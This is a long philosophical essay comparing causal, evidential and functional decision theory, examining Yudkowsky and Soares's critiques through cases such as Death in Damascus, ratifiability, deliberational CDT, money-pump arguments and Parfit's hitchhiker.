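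Carl also doesn't need to borrow the graph. In the one the paper gives him, he holds his predisposition fixed, and a man who is predisposed to take both boxes but takes one is merely acting out of character. The disputed sentence therefore doesn't describe the paper's own model of a causal decision theorist. It could be true of him only if someone added the function to his graph as a separate node, and even then the impossibility wouldn't follow. This supports Schwarz's remark that even Pearl's theory "plausibly" doesn't appeal to impossible propositions when an agent evaluates ordinary options.

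MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, offer a tidier way to state the difference. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, called its "mechanism", that sets how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the rule to the decision and another to the mechanism of the prediction, because the prediction depends on how the agent decides. An EDT agent conditions on the decision, which gives her evidence about her rule and so about the prediction. A CDT agent intervenes on the decision, which cuts it off from the rule, so it gives her no evidence about the prediction. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule.

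MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a rule instead of an act and uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. The notion of causation matters in the prisoner's dilemma between twins, where both players run the same source code, which compiles into a policy on each side. If the agent supposes a physical change in how the code compiled on her side, her twin's policy stays the same and she still does better by defecting. If she supposes a change in how the code compiles everywhere, her twin's policy changes with hers and she cooperates.

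They also describe an experiment that would supply the probabilities a CDT agent needs. A researcher would find similar agents who face the same problem, assign each an act at random, and record the payoffs. The researcher would have to assign the acts from outside the system so that the predictor couldn't foresee them. Some subjects would then take one box even though their own decision rule would have had them take two. This is the situation that the disputed sentence describes, and it is possible. Assigned acts may still be a poor guide to chosen ones, as the earlier objections to interventionist theories suggest, but that objection is separate from the charge that CDT reasons about impossible situations.

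### Lewis's worlds and Joyce's supposition

Lewis and Joyce don't use graphs, so for them the question is what situation the agent is supposing when she supposes that she takes one box. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the nearest world in which she does so has the same past as ours until shortly before the act. Then something small happens that our laws forbid, perhaps an extra neuron firing, and she takes one box. The prediction and the contents of the box stay as they were. Whether the output of her deliberation changes depends on where the neuron is. If it is in the part of her brain that deliberates, she decides on one box, as Schwarz would have it. If it controls her arm, she decides on two boxes but her arm moves to take only one. A causal decision theorist has good reason to prefer the world in which she decides on one box, because she wants to evaluate a choice rather than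 an involuntary movement. But both worlds are possible, and arithmetic is the same in each.

Lewis's formula for expected utility gives Schwarz firmer support. Within each dependency hypothesis, the agent evaluates one-boxing as if she had learned that she one-boxed. From that, she would normally conclude that one-boxing was the output of her deliberation. Her opinion about the output therefore changes with the act, but her credence in each hypothesis about the box doesn't. On the hypothesis that the box is empty, she considers herself a one-boxer whom the predictor misjudged.

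Joyce's formula doesn't settle whether causal decision theory reasons about impossible situations. In one possibility, the function's output, the prediction and the act are all two-boxing. When the agent supposes causally that she one-boxes, she moves her credence in that possibility to one where she takes one box and the prediction is unchanged. Whether the function still outputs two-boxing there depends on her judgement about what would have been the case. The payoff is the same either way, so this judgement doesn't affect her decision.

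| Version of CDT | The function's output when she supposes one-boxing |
|---|---|
| Causal graph with the function as a separate node | Stays fixed, but no longer controls the act |
| Carl's own graph | Does not appear; his predisposition stays fixed |
| Mechanised graph | The decision rule stays fixed, but no longer controls the act |
| Lewis's formula | Normally changes with the act |
| Joyce's formula | Depends on her judgement about what would have been the case |

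None of these versions requires the agent to keep the output and the obedient body fixed while changing the act, so it is false that CDT in general reasons about impossible situations. Yudkowsky and Soares also didn't need that claim to answer the dominance argument. Their main reply, that each theory has its own way of imagining alternatives and so its own notion of dominance, doesn't depend on any claim about impossibility.

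### Predictors who are never wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares have better evidence for a related claim. In a later section titled "Impossible Interventions", Carl plays against a perfect predictor and leaves with $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, he says he would have left with nothing, so he is imagining a case in which a perfect predictor was wrong.

Causal decision theorists do reason about situations that the agent is certain won't happen, and some do so openly. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, which defends CDT, describes a choice between two boxes with identical contents. Both hold $100 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take the left box, and $10 if it foresaw that she would take the right. She is certain the prediction is accurate. By EDT, the left box is worth $100 and the right box $10. Gallow says the agent has no more reason to take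 one than the other, because each would give her the same amount. To work this out, she has to consider taking the right box when both hold $100, which she is certain won't happen.

An agent can be certain that something won't happen even though it is possible. A predictor who never makes a mistake could still have made one, unless the puzzle stipulates otherwise. The agent's certainty does cause a technical problem for Lewis's formula, because she has to calculate the value of an act on a supposition she gives zero probability, and the usual definition of conditional probability doesn't cover this. She would need either a broader definition, which Schwarz notes many writers have favoured, or some small doubt about the predictor.

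Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases suggests that imagining a predictor's mistake is not a defect in itself. An agent hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor then sends her a letter. The predictor sends it only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. Carl refuses to pay because paying can't affect the termites. If he has termites, he thinks that if he had paid, he would still have had the letter and the termites, and the predictor would have been wrong. Fiona also refuses, but she thinks that if she had paid, the letter would never have come. Yudkowsky and Soares think refusing is correct, so in their view Carl gets the right answer, even though he does so by imagining the kind of predictor's mistake they object to.

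They later concede that "Both hypotheticals contain impossibilities", since Carl imagines perfect predictors failing and Fiona imagines not having seen what she has seen. They call the difference practical, because Fiona ends up richer. If so, impossibility gives no independent reason to prefer FDT, and the argument depends on whether getting richer is the right test.

### Determinism and news from the future

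A related problem does trouble causal decision theorists. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the past and the laws settle what the agent will do. To suppose that she does something else, she has to give up part of the past, part of the laws, or the connection between them and her act. In Skyrms's version, the agent considers the factors outside her influence. If those factors included the laws and enough of her brain's earlier state to settle her act, no other act could occur alongside them, and his formula would give the other acts no value.

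Lewis holds that if an agent whose act was determined had acted otherwise, the laws of nature would have been slightly different. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, used bets on the laws to attack CDT on this point. Suppose an agent is practically certain of a deterministic theory and can bet for or against it at even odds. She should obviously bet for it. But on Lewis's account, if she had made the bet she was not determined to make, the theory would have been false. If she is determined to bet for it, either bet would win, because the theory would have been false had she bet against it. If she is determined to bet against it, either bet would lose. A causal decision theorist who follows Lewis is therefore indifferent between the bets, and a small bribe would persuade her to bet against a theory she is practically certain is true.

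Yudkowsky and Soares use determinism to defend FDT. A deterministic CDT agent can perform only one act, they argue, just as a function can have only one output for a given input, so anyone who denies that FDT agents control their function must also deny that CDT agents control their acts. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because determinism makes a different act impossible only given the actual past and laws. The agent performs that act in some possible worlds with a different past or different laws, but there is no possible world in which the function has a different output for the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares also attribute to the causal decision theorist, again without a citation, the argument that agents "do well" by imagining different acts. This is an odd argument to attribute to people who accept that CDT agents do badly in Newcomb's problem.

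Bentham's Bulldog thinks the problem never arises, because under CDT the agent holds fixed only the facts about which things depend causally on her act, "not the initial conditions". This describes Lewis's formula reasonably well but Gallow's version poorly. In Gallow's version, when the agent supposes a different choice, she must hold fixed everything causally independent of her choice, which surely includes the distant past.

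Gallow has a good reason for the requirement, because without it an agent could take a bet she knows she will lose. Suppose she can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and a reliable oracle has told her it will land tails. If she supposes that she bets and gives heads its 50% chance, betting is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so she bets. If she holds the result fixed at tails, because her bet doesn't affect it, betting is worth −$50 and she declines.

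Without some limit, however, the requirement would lead to contradiction in a deterministic world, because the past and the laws are both independent of the agent's choice. Gallow discusses a similar difficulty in another case. Santa has left a toy for either you or your sister and a lump of coal for the other. You may put a decorative sticker on either gift, and an oracle who has seen the future tells you that the gift you choose will contain the toy. Suppose you put the sticker on your own gift, which does contain the toy. To work out what would have happened if you had put it on your sister's, you can't hold your whole causal past fixed, because your choice causes the oracle's announcement and so lies in its own causal past. Gallow instead considers a situation in which your choice doesn't depend on its causal past. In that situation, the sticker would have gone on the coal.

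This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares attributed to CDT, since the agent imagines an act without its usual causes. But Gallow published it only in 2022, and an act with unusual causes, or none, is still possible.

Causal decision theorists disagree about the verdict in the sticker case. On Gallow's version, your credence that you have the toy is 0.5 wherever you imagine putting the sticker, so it doesn't matter where the sticker goes. Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2016 that you should suppose the act before taking the oracle's news into account. If you suppose you put the sticker on your own gift, and then add the news that the stickered gift contains the toy, you become certain that you have the toy. If you suppose you put the sticker on your sister's gift, you become certain that she does. Hitchcock's agent therefore puts the sticker on her own gift and never gives weight to a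 possibility that contradicts the news. Gallow objects that a sticker can't change what Santa left. The disagreement shows that philosophers take seriously which known facts an agent may ignore when she deliberates, but neither Gallow nor Hitchcock asks her to suppose that mathematics is different.

### Agents that are programs

Abram Demski, in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that a causal decision theorist ultimately has to make suppositions about mathematics, because physics is mathematics and she makes suppositions about physical events. He appeals to the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that the universe is a mathematical structure. Demski argues that a causal decision theorist should be able to accept this hypothesis and still make decisions, and that if it is true, every claim about what she might have done is a claim about a mathematical object.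 He adds that this is "far from obvious" and that he doesn't expect ready agreement.

The argument is easiest to assess for an agent that is a computer program and knows its own code. If such an agent can prove that its code outputs two-boxing, it can still consider one-boxing without supposing that any mathematical truth is false. It can suppose that its computer misfires or that it is running a different program. Even in Tegmark's universe, it can suppose that it belongs to a different mathematical structure.

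Imagining an act as the result of a misfire can lead an agent to choose badly, as a case that Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT shows. An agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she will need a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent who is nearly certain that she will take the $1 treats taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. A causal decision theorist would make the same mistake if she imagined taking the $100 by imagining that a ray made her do it. She has to imagine the act without the misfire's side effects, which is easy to represent on a causal graph but harder to describe as a complete situation. Demski is right that CDT is unfinished here, even if the remaining work isn't about false mathematics.

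Learning raises a more practical difficulty. In reply to the complaint that nobody knows how to find the dependencies FDT needs, Demski asks what a robot would conclude if it repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to discover that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent. He argues that existing methods for finding causes were not designed for uncertainty about mathematics, and that a robot that applied them naively might learn a graph in which its act and its copy's act change together. If it then applied the CDT equation to that graph, it would cooperate.

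## Unstable choices and ratifiability

As an agent deliberates, she learns what she is about to do, and sometimes this changes which act looks best. Schwarz thinks critics of CDT overlook this. In *Dicing with death*, a blog post on one such case, he writes that "almost every apparent counterexample to CDT" neglects the way a rational agent deliberates. If that is true of the MIRI papers, they criticize an agent who calculates once and never reconsiders, and many causal decision theorists would deny that she represents their theory.

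### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper (1978) took the standard example from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting, because Death had known they would meet there. In the decision problem, Death predicted yesterday which city the agent would choose, and he will be there tomorrow. If she is in the other city, she lives. Because Death has already made his prediction, her choice has no effect on where he goes.

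Suppose that she values survival at $1,000,000, that the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000, and that Death predicts correctly 99% of the time. Let t be her credence that she will travel. Her credence that Death will be in Aleppo is then

d = 0.99t + 0.01(1 − t)

She can't influence where Death is, so under CDT staying is worth d × $1,000,000 and travelling is worth (1 − d) × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

| Her credence that she will travel | Value of staying | Value of travelling |
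|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | $989,000 |
| 10% | $108,000 | $891,000 |
| 40% | $402,000 | $597,000 |
| about 49.95% | $499,500 | $499,500 |
| 60% | $598,000 | $401,000 |
| 100% | $990,000 | $9,000 |

The more she expects to go to one city, the better the other looks. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Gibbard and Harper's summary: "Thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other."

EDT does not have this problem. The agent would expect $10,000 if she learned that she had stayed and $9,000 if she learned that she had travelled, so she stays. A functional decision theorist lets Death's prediction vary with her decision, gets the same two amounts, and also stays.

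### Jeffrey's test

Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) as an amendment to EDT. He distinguished deciding on an act from performing it, since an agent can decide on one thing and end up doing another. An act is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has decided on it, performing it is at least as good as performing any alternative. Under Jeffrey's amended theory, the agent should choose a ratifiable act.

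In Newcomb's problem, the amendment makes EDT recommend two-boxing, as CDT does. If the agent supposes she has decided to one-box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. Taking it alone is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she supposes she has decided to two-box, taking only the opaque box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

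In Death in Damascus, neither act passes Jeffrey's test. An agent who has decided to stay would do better to travel, with an expected payoff of $989,000 instead of $10,000. An agent who has decided to travel would do better to stay, with $990,000 instead of $9,000.

Causal decision theorists can use the same test, and Schwarz thinks they should. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz describes a choice between a black box and a white one, both filled by a near-perfect predictor. If the predictor expected the agent to take the black box, she put $2 in it and $1,000,000 in the white box. If she expected the agent to take the white box, she put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black box. An undecided agent values the white box at $500,000.50 and the black at $501. But once the agent decides on white, the agent can be almost sure that the white box holds $1 and the black box $1,000, and Schwarz says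 a rational agent should take that into account.

He also says that "standard formulations" of CDT favour the white box for the undecided agent. He therefore thinks causal decision theorists ought to add reconsideration to the theory, or at least make it explicit. Critics who apply Lewis's or Joyce's formula to the agent's initial beliefs are using the theory as its defenders usually state it, but they can still be accused of ignoring its best version.

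### Deliberational CDT

The usual model of that development comes from Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). At each stage, the agent compares the value of each act with the value of her present state of indecision, and leans towards any act that does better. Suppose she begins 90% confident that she will stay in Damascus. Staying is then worth $108,000 and travelling $891,000, so her state of indecision is worth 0.9 × $108,000 + 0.1 × $891,000 = $186,300. This is far less than the value of travelling, so she becomes more inclined to travel. As she does, she grows more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and the advantage of travelling shrinks.

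Frank Arntzenius (2008) and Joyce (2012, 2018) built on this model. Levinstein and Soares explain Joyce's reason for it. The agent regards herself as someone who does what has the highest expected utility, so the result of her first calculation is evidence about what she will do, and hence about where Death is. Her first calculation could not take that evidence into account. She should therefore update on the result and calculate again:

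Pₙ₊₁(·) = Pₙ(· given Uₙ)

Here Pₙ is her credence function at stage n, and Uₙ is the set of values she has just calculated for her options. Exactly how she should update is subtle, but Levinstein and Soares require only that she become more confident of acts that look attractive and that she not jump straight to certainty. She stops when another round would change nothing, which happens here when her credence in travelling is about 49.95%.

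Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do then. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce permits her to go to either city, while Arntzenius holds that CDT specifies only what she should believe about her choice, not which act is rational. Levinstein and Soares find Arntzenius's view unattractive because a decision theory is supposed to guide action.

At the stable point, the CDT agent expects either city to be worth $499,500 to her. But agents who stay average $10,000, agents who travel average $9,000, and agents who do each about half the time average about $9,500. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore criticize her for wasting $1,000 on a pointless journey about half the time, and for acting as if she had at least an even chance of survival when she knows she will almost certainly die.

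Levinstein and Soares don't accuse the causal decision theorist of a false belief. They write that Carl, their model CDT agent, "never believes that he can escape Death", and he would predict his own death if asked. A causal decision theorist can therefore answer that the $499,500 measures what each act would achieve given the agent's uncertainty about where Death already is. The agent uses this figure only to compare acts, not as a forecast. If asked for a forecast, she would say about $9,500. Wherever she goes, she can truthfully say that she would probably have lived if she had gone to the other city. Levinstein and Soares call this "cold comfort", since she knew beforehand that she would be able to say it.

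If average winnings are the right test, CDT costs her only about $500 here. More money is at stake when someone offers her a third option and she compares it with the $499,500.

### Ratification in the MIRI papers

In the opening sections of *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss ratification almost entirely as a way to fix EDT. They note that Jeffrey's procedure produces a version of EDT that smokes in the smoking lesion problem and two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they present it as an advantage of FDT that its agents don't need the procedure. They don't mention in these sections that causal decision theorists also use ratification.

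Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that ratification can't rescue EDT in the termite case, where an agent gets the letter only if her house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. They say an EDT agent pays even if she knows that she is going to pay. Whether Jeffrey's test would stop her depends on whether the predictor foresees her decision or her action. If the predictor foresees her decision, then supposing she has decided to pay, the house is sound and she would save $1,000 by failing to pay, so paying is not ratifiable and refusing is. If the predictor infallibly foresees her action, failing to pay would mean that the house had termites, so paying is ratifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate an infallible predictor, so their claim holds in their version. But they call it "a trivial exercise" to substitute a fallible one, and if that predictor foresees decisions but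 not failures to carry them out, Jeffrey's test would make the EDT agent refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares's section on CDT's failings covers agents who reconsider, so it would be false to accuse them of attacking a CDT that never does. Carl expects to stay, sees that he should travel, updates his beliefs, sees that he should stay, and so on. Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways for him to escape this loop. He can keep a false belief about where he is going, revise his beliefs until Death arrives, or give up after some number of rounds. He can also reach a stable state of uncertainty by using a source of pseudorandomness that Death can predict but he can't. They credit this last idea to Arntzenius, report that Joyce endorses a similar procedure, and give its result as 50.05% for Damascus and 49.95% for Aleppo.

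Their description of it lacks detail, however. Carl keeps changing his mind because each time he does, he becomes nearly certain of his new plan. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain that Skyrms's agent settles because she adjusts gradually. They also have Joyce's agent use her pseudorandom source to choose a city with the settled probabilities, whereas on Levinstein and Soares's account, Joyce merely permits either city. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the versions of Arntzenius and Joyce do no better than the others, but they "omit the technical details" and refer readers to Ahmed. Soares knew the details, since he and Levinstein set them out in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) consists of his replies to questions about that paper.

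*Cheating Death in Damascus* is much the fairer of the two papers on this point. Levinstein and Soares present deliberational CDT as a leading version of the theory and give Joyce's reasons for it before arguing against it. They even defend it in one case, Andy Egan's Psychopath Button (2007), in which you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but you are confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and you would much rather live among psychopaths than die. If you start out confident that you are not a psychopath, you find pressing attractive. As you lean towards it, you begin to suspect that you are one, and you end up fairly sure that you won't press. Levinstein and Soares conclude that Joyce's version gets the case "close to right", contrary to what Egan had argued, although you may still press with a small probability.

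They are less careful with Murder Lesion, which Joyce discusses. You are deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30 because he will take revenge, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands tremble. Of people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and all of those shots miss. Of people without it, 10% shoot, and all of those shots hit. As you become more confident that you will shoot, you also become more confident that you have the lesion. You settle when your credence in the lesion is 25%, because shooting then has the same expected value as not shooting (0.25 × −30 + 0.75 × 10 = 0).

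In the preprint, Levinstein and Soares infer that CDT agents will shoot with 25% probability however strong the correlation is. They confuse the credence in the lesion with the chance of shooting, which is about 32% on these figures. The two are about equal when nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion and nearly everyone who doesn't shoot lacks it. In that case, the agents lose about 7.5 on average, and Levinstein and Soares call it irrational to do predictably worse than people who never shoot.

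They treat their own theory, FDT, more gently. They say that Murder Lesion is underspecified for an FDT agent, and add details on which the lesion sometimes takes over her behaviour but doesn't affect her reasoning when her reasoning is in control. The lesion is then 20% likely whichever way she decides, so shooting is worth 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2 when her decision determines what she does, and she shoots. But a CDT agent who knew those details could also treat her decision as no evidence of the lesion, and she too would shoot, without any instability. The comparison counts against CDT only because the two agents face different versions of the problem.

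### Dicing with Death

Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a coin to the story. The agent can pay a small fee to choose her city by tossing a truly random coin. Death can foresee whether she will pay but not how the coin will land. Yudkowsky and Soares set the fee at $1.

With the figures used so far, an agent who buys the coin survives half the time and pays for the journey half the time, so she averages $500,000 − $500 − $1 = $499,499. If she doesn't buy it, she averages at most $10,000. But a CDT agent who has come to see the odds as even values going to either city at $499,500, so buying the coin looks $1 worse to her and she declines it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Carl explaining that he would "rather take my chances with certain death", and they call his behaviour "wildly irrational".

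In his referee report, Schwarz objects that most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT gets this case wrong, and he refers to his blog post for his own answer. There he first points out that an undecided agent needs something to break the tie, and that the result depends on whether Death can foresee how it will break. He doesn't argue that CDT gives the right verdict in Ahmed's version. He scores death as 0, survival as 10 and the fee as f.

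| What Death can foresee | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − f |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | apparently 0 | 5 − f |
| Both | apparently 0 | 0 |

CDT does better when Death can't foresee the tie-break. But Levinstein and Soares reasonably exclude those situations, because Death is supposed to be a reliable predictor and wouldn't be one if he couldn't foresee how an undecided person would end up acting. In Ahmed's case, Death foresees the tie-break but not the coin.

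There, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision. An undecided agent's state is normally worth the weighted average of her options' values, but here she knows that Death has foreseen how her indecision will end, so the state is worth 0. Going directly to either city looks worth 5 to her, so she should not rest in indecision. No choice is stable either. Deciding on one city makes the other look better, and if she is sure that she will buy the coin, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city and would rather go to one of them without paying.

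Schwarz calls this "a little awkward" but defends it with a case in which you would lose your arms if you tossed the coin. If you were confident that you were going to toss it, walking straight to Aleppo would seem to give you the same chance of survival with your arms intact. He thinks people find the coin obviously rational because they assume that some option must be rational. He suggests that decision theory might have no answer here, or might need a further rule for choosing among unstable states. If the agent ranks these states by how well she would expect to do in each, deciding to toss the coin comes first.

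So Schwarz's best answer to Ahmed is either that CDT has no verdict or that, with an extra rule, it agrees with Ahmed. This fits his claim that he knows of no case where CDT gives a problematic verdict, but only if giving no verdict doesn't count as one. In a later post, *Decision problems without equilibria*, he says he is not sure what to say about such cases. He is right that Yudkowsky and Soares had not shown that every careful version of CDT refuses the coin, but they had found a real difficulty for CDT.

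Schwarz also complains that Ahmed mentions the deliberational reply only in a footnote and "misleadingly presents it as an alternative to CDT". Ahmed is an academic philosopher writing in *Analysis*, a leading journal, so the disagreement about what counts as CDT also exists within academic philosophy.

### Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares anticipated part of Schwarz's answer. They concede in a footnote that some version of CDT other than Joyce's or Arntzenius's might buy the coin, and they offer another case meant to cover every standard version. In this case, the agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Survival is worth $1,000 to her, and Death is a perfect predictor. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

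| Her choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, the agent would do better in each of the two cities, Aleppo and Damascus, than on Olympus. Deliberation doesn't change that, so a CDT agent never climbs Olympus. She goes to one of the cities, dies there and gets nothing. EDT and FDT agents climb, meet Death at the top and get $500. Levinstein and Soares allow one possible exception among CDT agents, those who follow Spohn's one-boxing version of the theory.

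They are right that their opponents must accept this verdict. But the case is a poor replacement for the coin because it has the structure of Newcomb's problem, in which one option is worse whatever the predictor has done, yet the people who take it end up richer. A philosopher who already accepts that two-boxers end up poorer has no new reason to be troubled. Levinstein and Soares wanted cases with clearer verdicts than Newcomb's problem, which they admit is too contested to settle anything. The coin may be such a case, since even a committed two-boxer might want to buy it.

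### Taking money from causal decision theorists

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that someone could turn Carl's refusal of the coin into a "money-pump", a way of taking money from him repeatedly, but they don't give the details. The LessWrong wiki entry *Death in Damascus* describes a simple attempt, in which the agent chooses a city and may also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. If she is almost certain that she will stay in Damascus, she thinks that going to Aleppo would almost certainly save her, so going there with a ticket looks about $10 better than going without one. But the ticket never pays, because Death is never wrong about where she will be.

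The entry ascribes this mistake to a CDT agent who doesn't update her background beliefs, and *Death in Damascus* elsewhere distinguishes a "first-order version of CDT" from other versions. This label for the target is fair, and may even concede too much. Suppose that travel is free and that the agent has deliberated until the two cities look equally good. She gives herself a 50% chance of survival in either city, so a ticket seems to be worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. If she acts on those beliefs, she buys the ticket and loses her dollar. She avoids this loss if the bookie waits until she has chosen her city, because by then she knows that Death is there.

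Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, two computer scientists who work on AI, published a cleaner argument in "Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists" (*The Philosophical Quarterly*, 2021). In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are 75% accurate.

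The seller never predicts that the buyer will take both boxes, so at least one box always contains $3. The buyer's credences that each box contains money must therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. By CDT, that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, which is better than buying nothing. But whichever box she takes, there is only a 25% chance that it contains money, so she loses 25 cents on average. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the seller doesn't reward irrationality, and the buyer was free to walk away.

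The calculation holds for any credences the buyer has about her own choice, including those she reaches by deliberating. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't easily solve the problem either, because none of her options is ratifiable. If she has decided on one box, the other looks better. If she has decided to buy nothing, the seller has probably foreseen this and put $3 in both boxes, so buying one looks better. A causal decision theorist could give Schwarz's answer, that no option is stable and the theory gives no recommendation. If she then ranked the unstable states as he does, by how well she would expect to do in each, buying nothing would come out best, at 0 against an average loss of 25 cents for buying a box.

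Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to two days. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A CDT agent that expects to buy a box on Tuesday, and to lose 25 cents by doing so, pays the 20 cents. The agent has then lost money for certain, although it could have lost nothing by refusing both offers. Schwarz classes both their paper and one published the same year by Gallow, a defender of CDT, as arguments that CDT gives problematic recommendations in some sequences of choices.

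## Precommitment and self-modification

The buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale does so because she foresees that she will choose badly. A CDT agent can often do better. If she can bind herself in advance, or change the rule by which she will later choose, she can avoid much of the trouble that predictors cause her. Critics who overlooked these options would understate what a CDT agent can do. Schwarz and MacAskill both suggest remedies of this general kind in their posts. Neither says outright that Yudkowsky and Soares overlook such remedies, but a reader could easily conclude that *Functional Decision Theory* does.

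### Parfit's hitchhiker

The best-known case for binding comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal once they arrive but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

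Once in the city, a CDT agent keeps her money, because she is already safe and paying would gain her nothing. An EDT agent keeps hers too, because, given that she has arrived, paying would be evidence only that she was $1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. The driver believes a lie 1% of the time, so each expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

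Now suppose the CDT agent can sign a bond in the desert that makes the payment automatic. Her promise is then true, the driver believes it 99% of the time, and she expects 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010. The driver hasn't decided yet, so signing the bond can causally influence the decision. A CDT agent would therefore pay up to about $979,000 for the bond, although without it she would refuse to pay $1,000 in the city.

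These choices are consistent because the agent has different options in each place. In the desert she can choose whether to sign the bond. If there was no bond to sign, she can still choose in the city whether to pay, but the driver has already let her into the car, so paying can't change how convincing she was. She knew this in the desert too, and wanted the bond because it would make her unable to refuse to pay, not because she thought paying voluntarily would do her any good.

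Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes finding this confusion among undergraduates. Few of the students who favoured one-boxing were reasoning as evidential decision theorists. They argued that committing to one box would make the predictor likely to fill it, and many of them agreed, after some discussion, that the same reasoning supports taking one box even when both are transparent. EDT recommends taking both in that case. Schwarz accepts that anyone who can commit herself before the prediction should do so. But by committing he means what Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne called "binding" in 2004, where the agent in effect turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. On Schwarz's view, a rational agent might therefore end up one-boxing, though she could never rationally decide to.

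### What the critics say about binding

Right after telling the hitchhiker story, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that CDT and EDT agents would certainly do better if they could precommit to paying. They then say that both kinds of agent would precommit to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes if they had advance notice. Their most quotable line, "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents", comes after these concessions.

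One of their arguments even depends on the CDT agent's willingness to bind herself. Someone offers her two bonds. The first commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the predictor makes her prediction. The second commits her not to smoke in the smoking lesion case and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She eagerly accepts the first because, with the figures used earlier, it raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, and so her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. She refuses the second because it would leave her chance of cancer unchanged and cost her the $1,000 that smoking is worth to her.

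Yudkowsky and Soares credit this thought experiment to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* and cite the philosopher Simon Burgess for the CDT agent's response. Burgess's *The Newcomb problem* (2004) analyses the puzzle as a common cause problem, in which the agent can expect a good outcome from taking the dominated option and a worse one from taking the dominant option. According to Weber (2016), Burgess defends two-boxing by separating the moment when the agent reaches a conclusion about the opaque box from a later moment when she can take the other box as well.

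Yudkowsky and Soares infer from the two bonds that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion must differ in some way that matters to a decision, and they point again to the predictor's model of the agent. A causal decision theorist can explain the contrast more simply by timing, since the prediction comes after the first bond, while the lesion was there before the second. If someone offered the first bond after the predictor had left, a CDT agent would reject that one too. So the contrast shows that the two cases differ for an agent deciding whether to bind herself early, but not that they differ for an agent already standing in front of the boxes. It does prove that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't forget about binding.

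They also report that the causal decision theorists Burgess and Joyce "bite this bullet" and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time in this way. Their source for Joyce is a private conversation in 2015, which readers can't check. Burgess's later paper *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012) fits the description. It compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. Burgess argues that in both cases you can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it.

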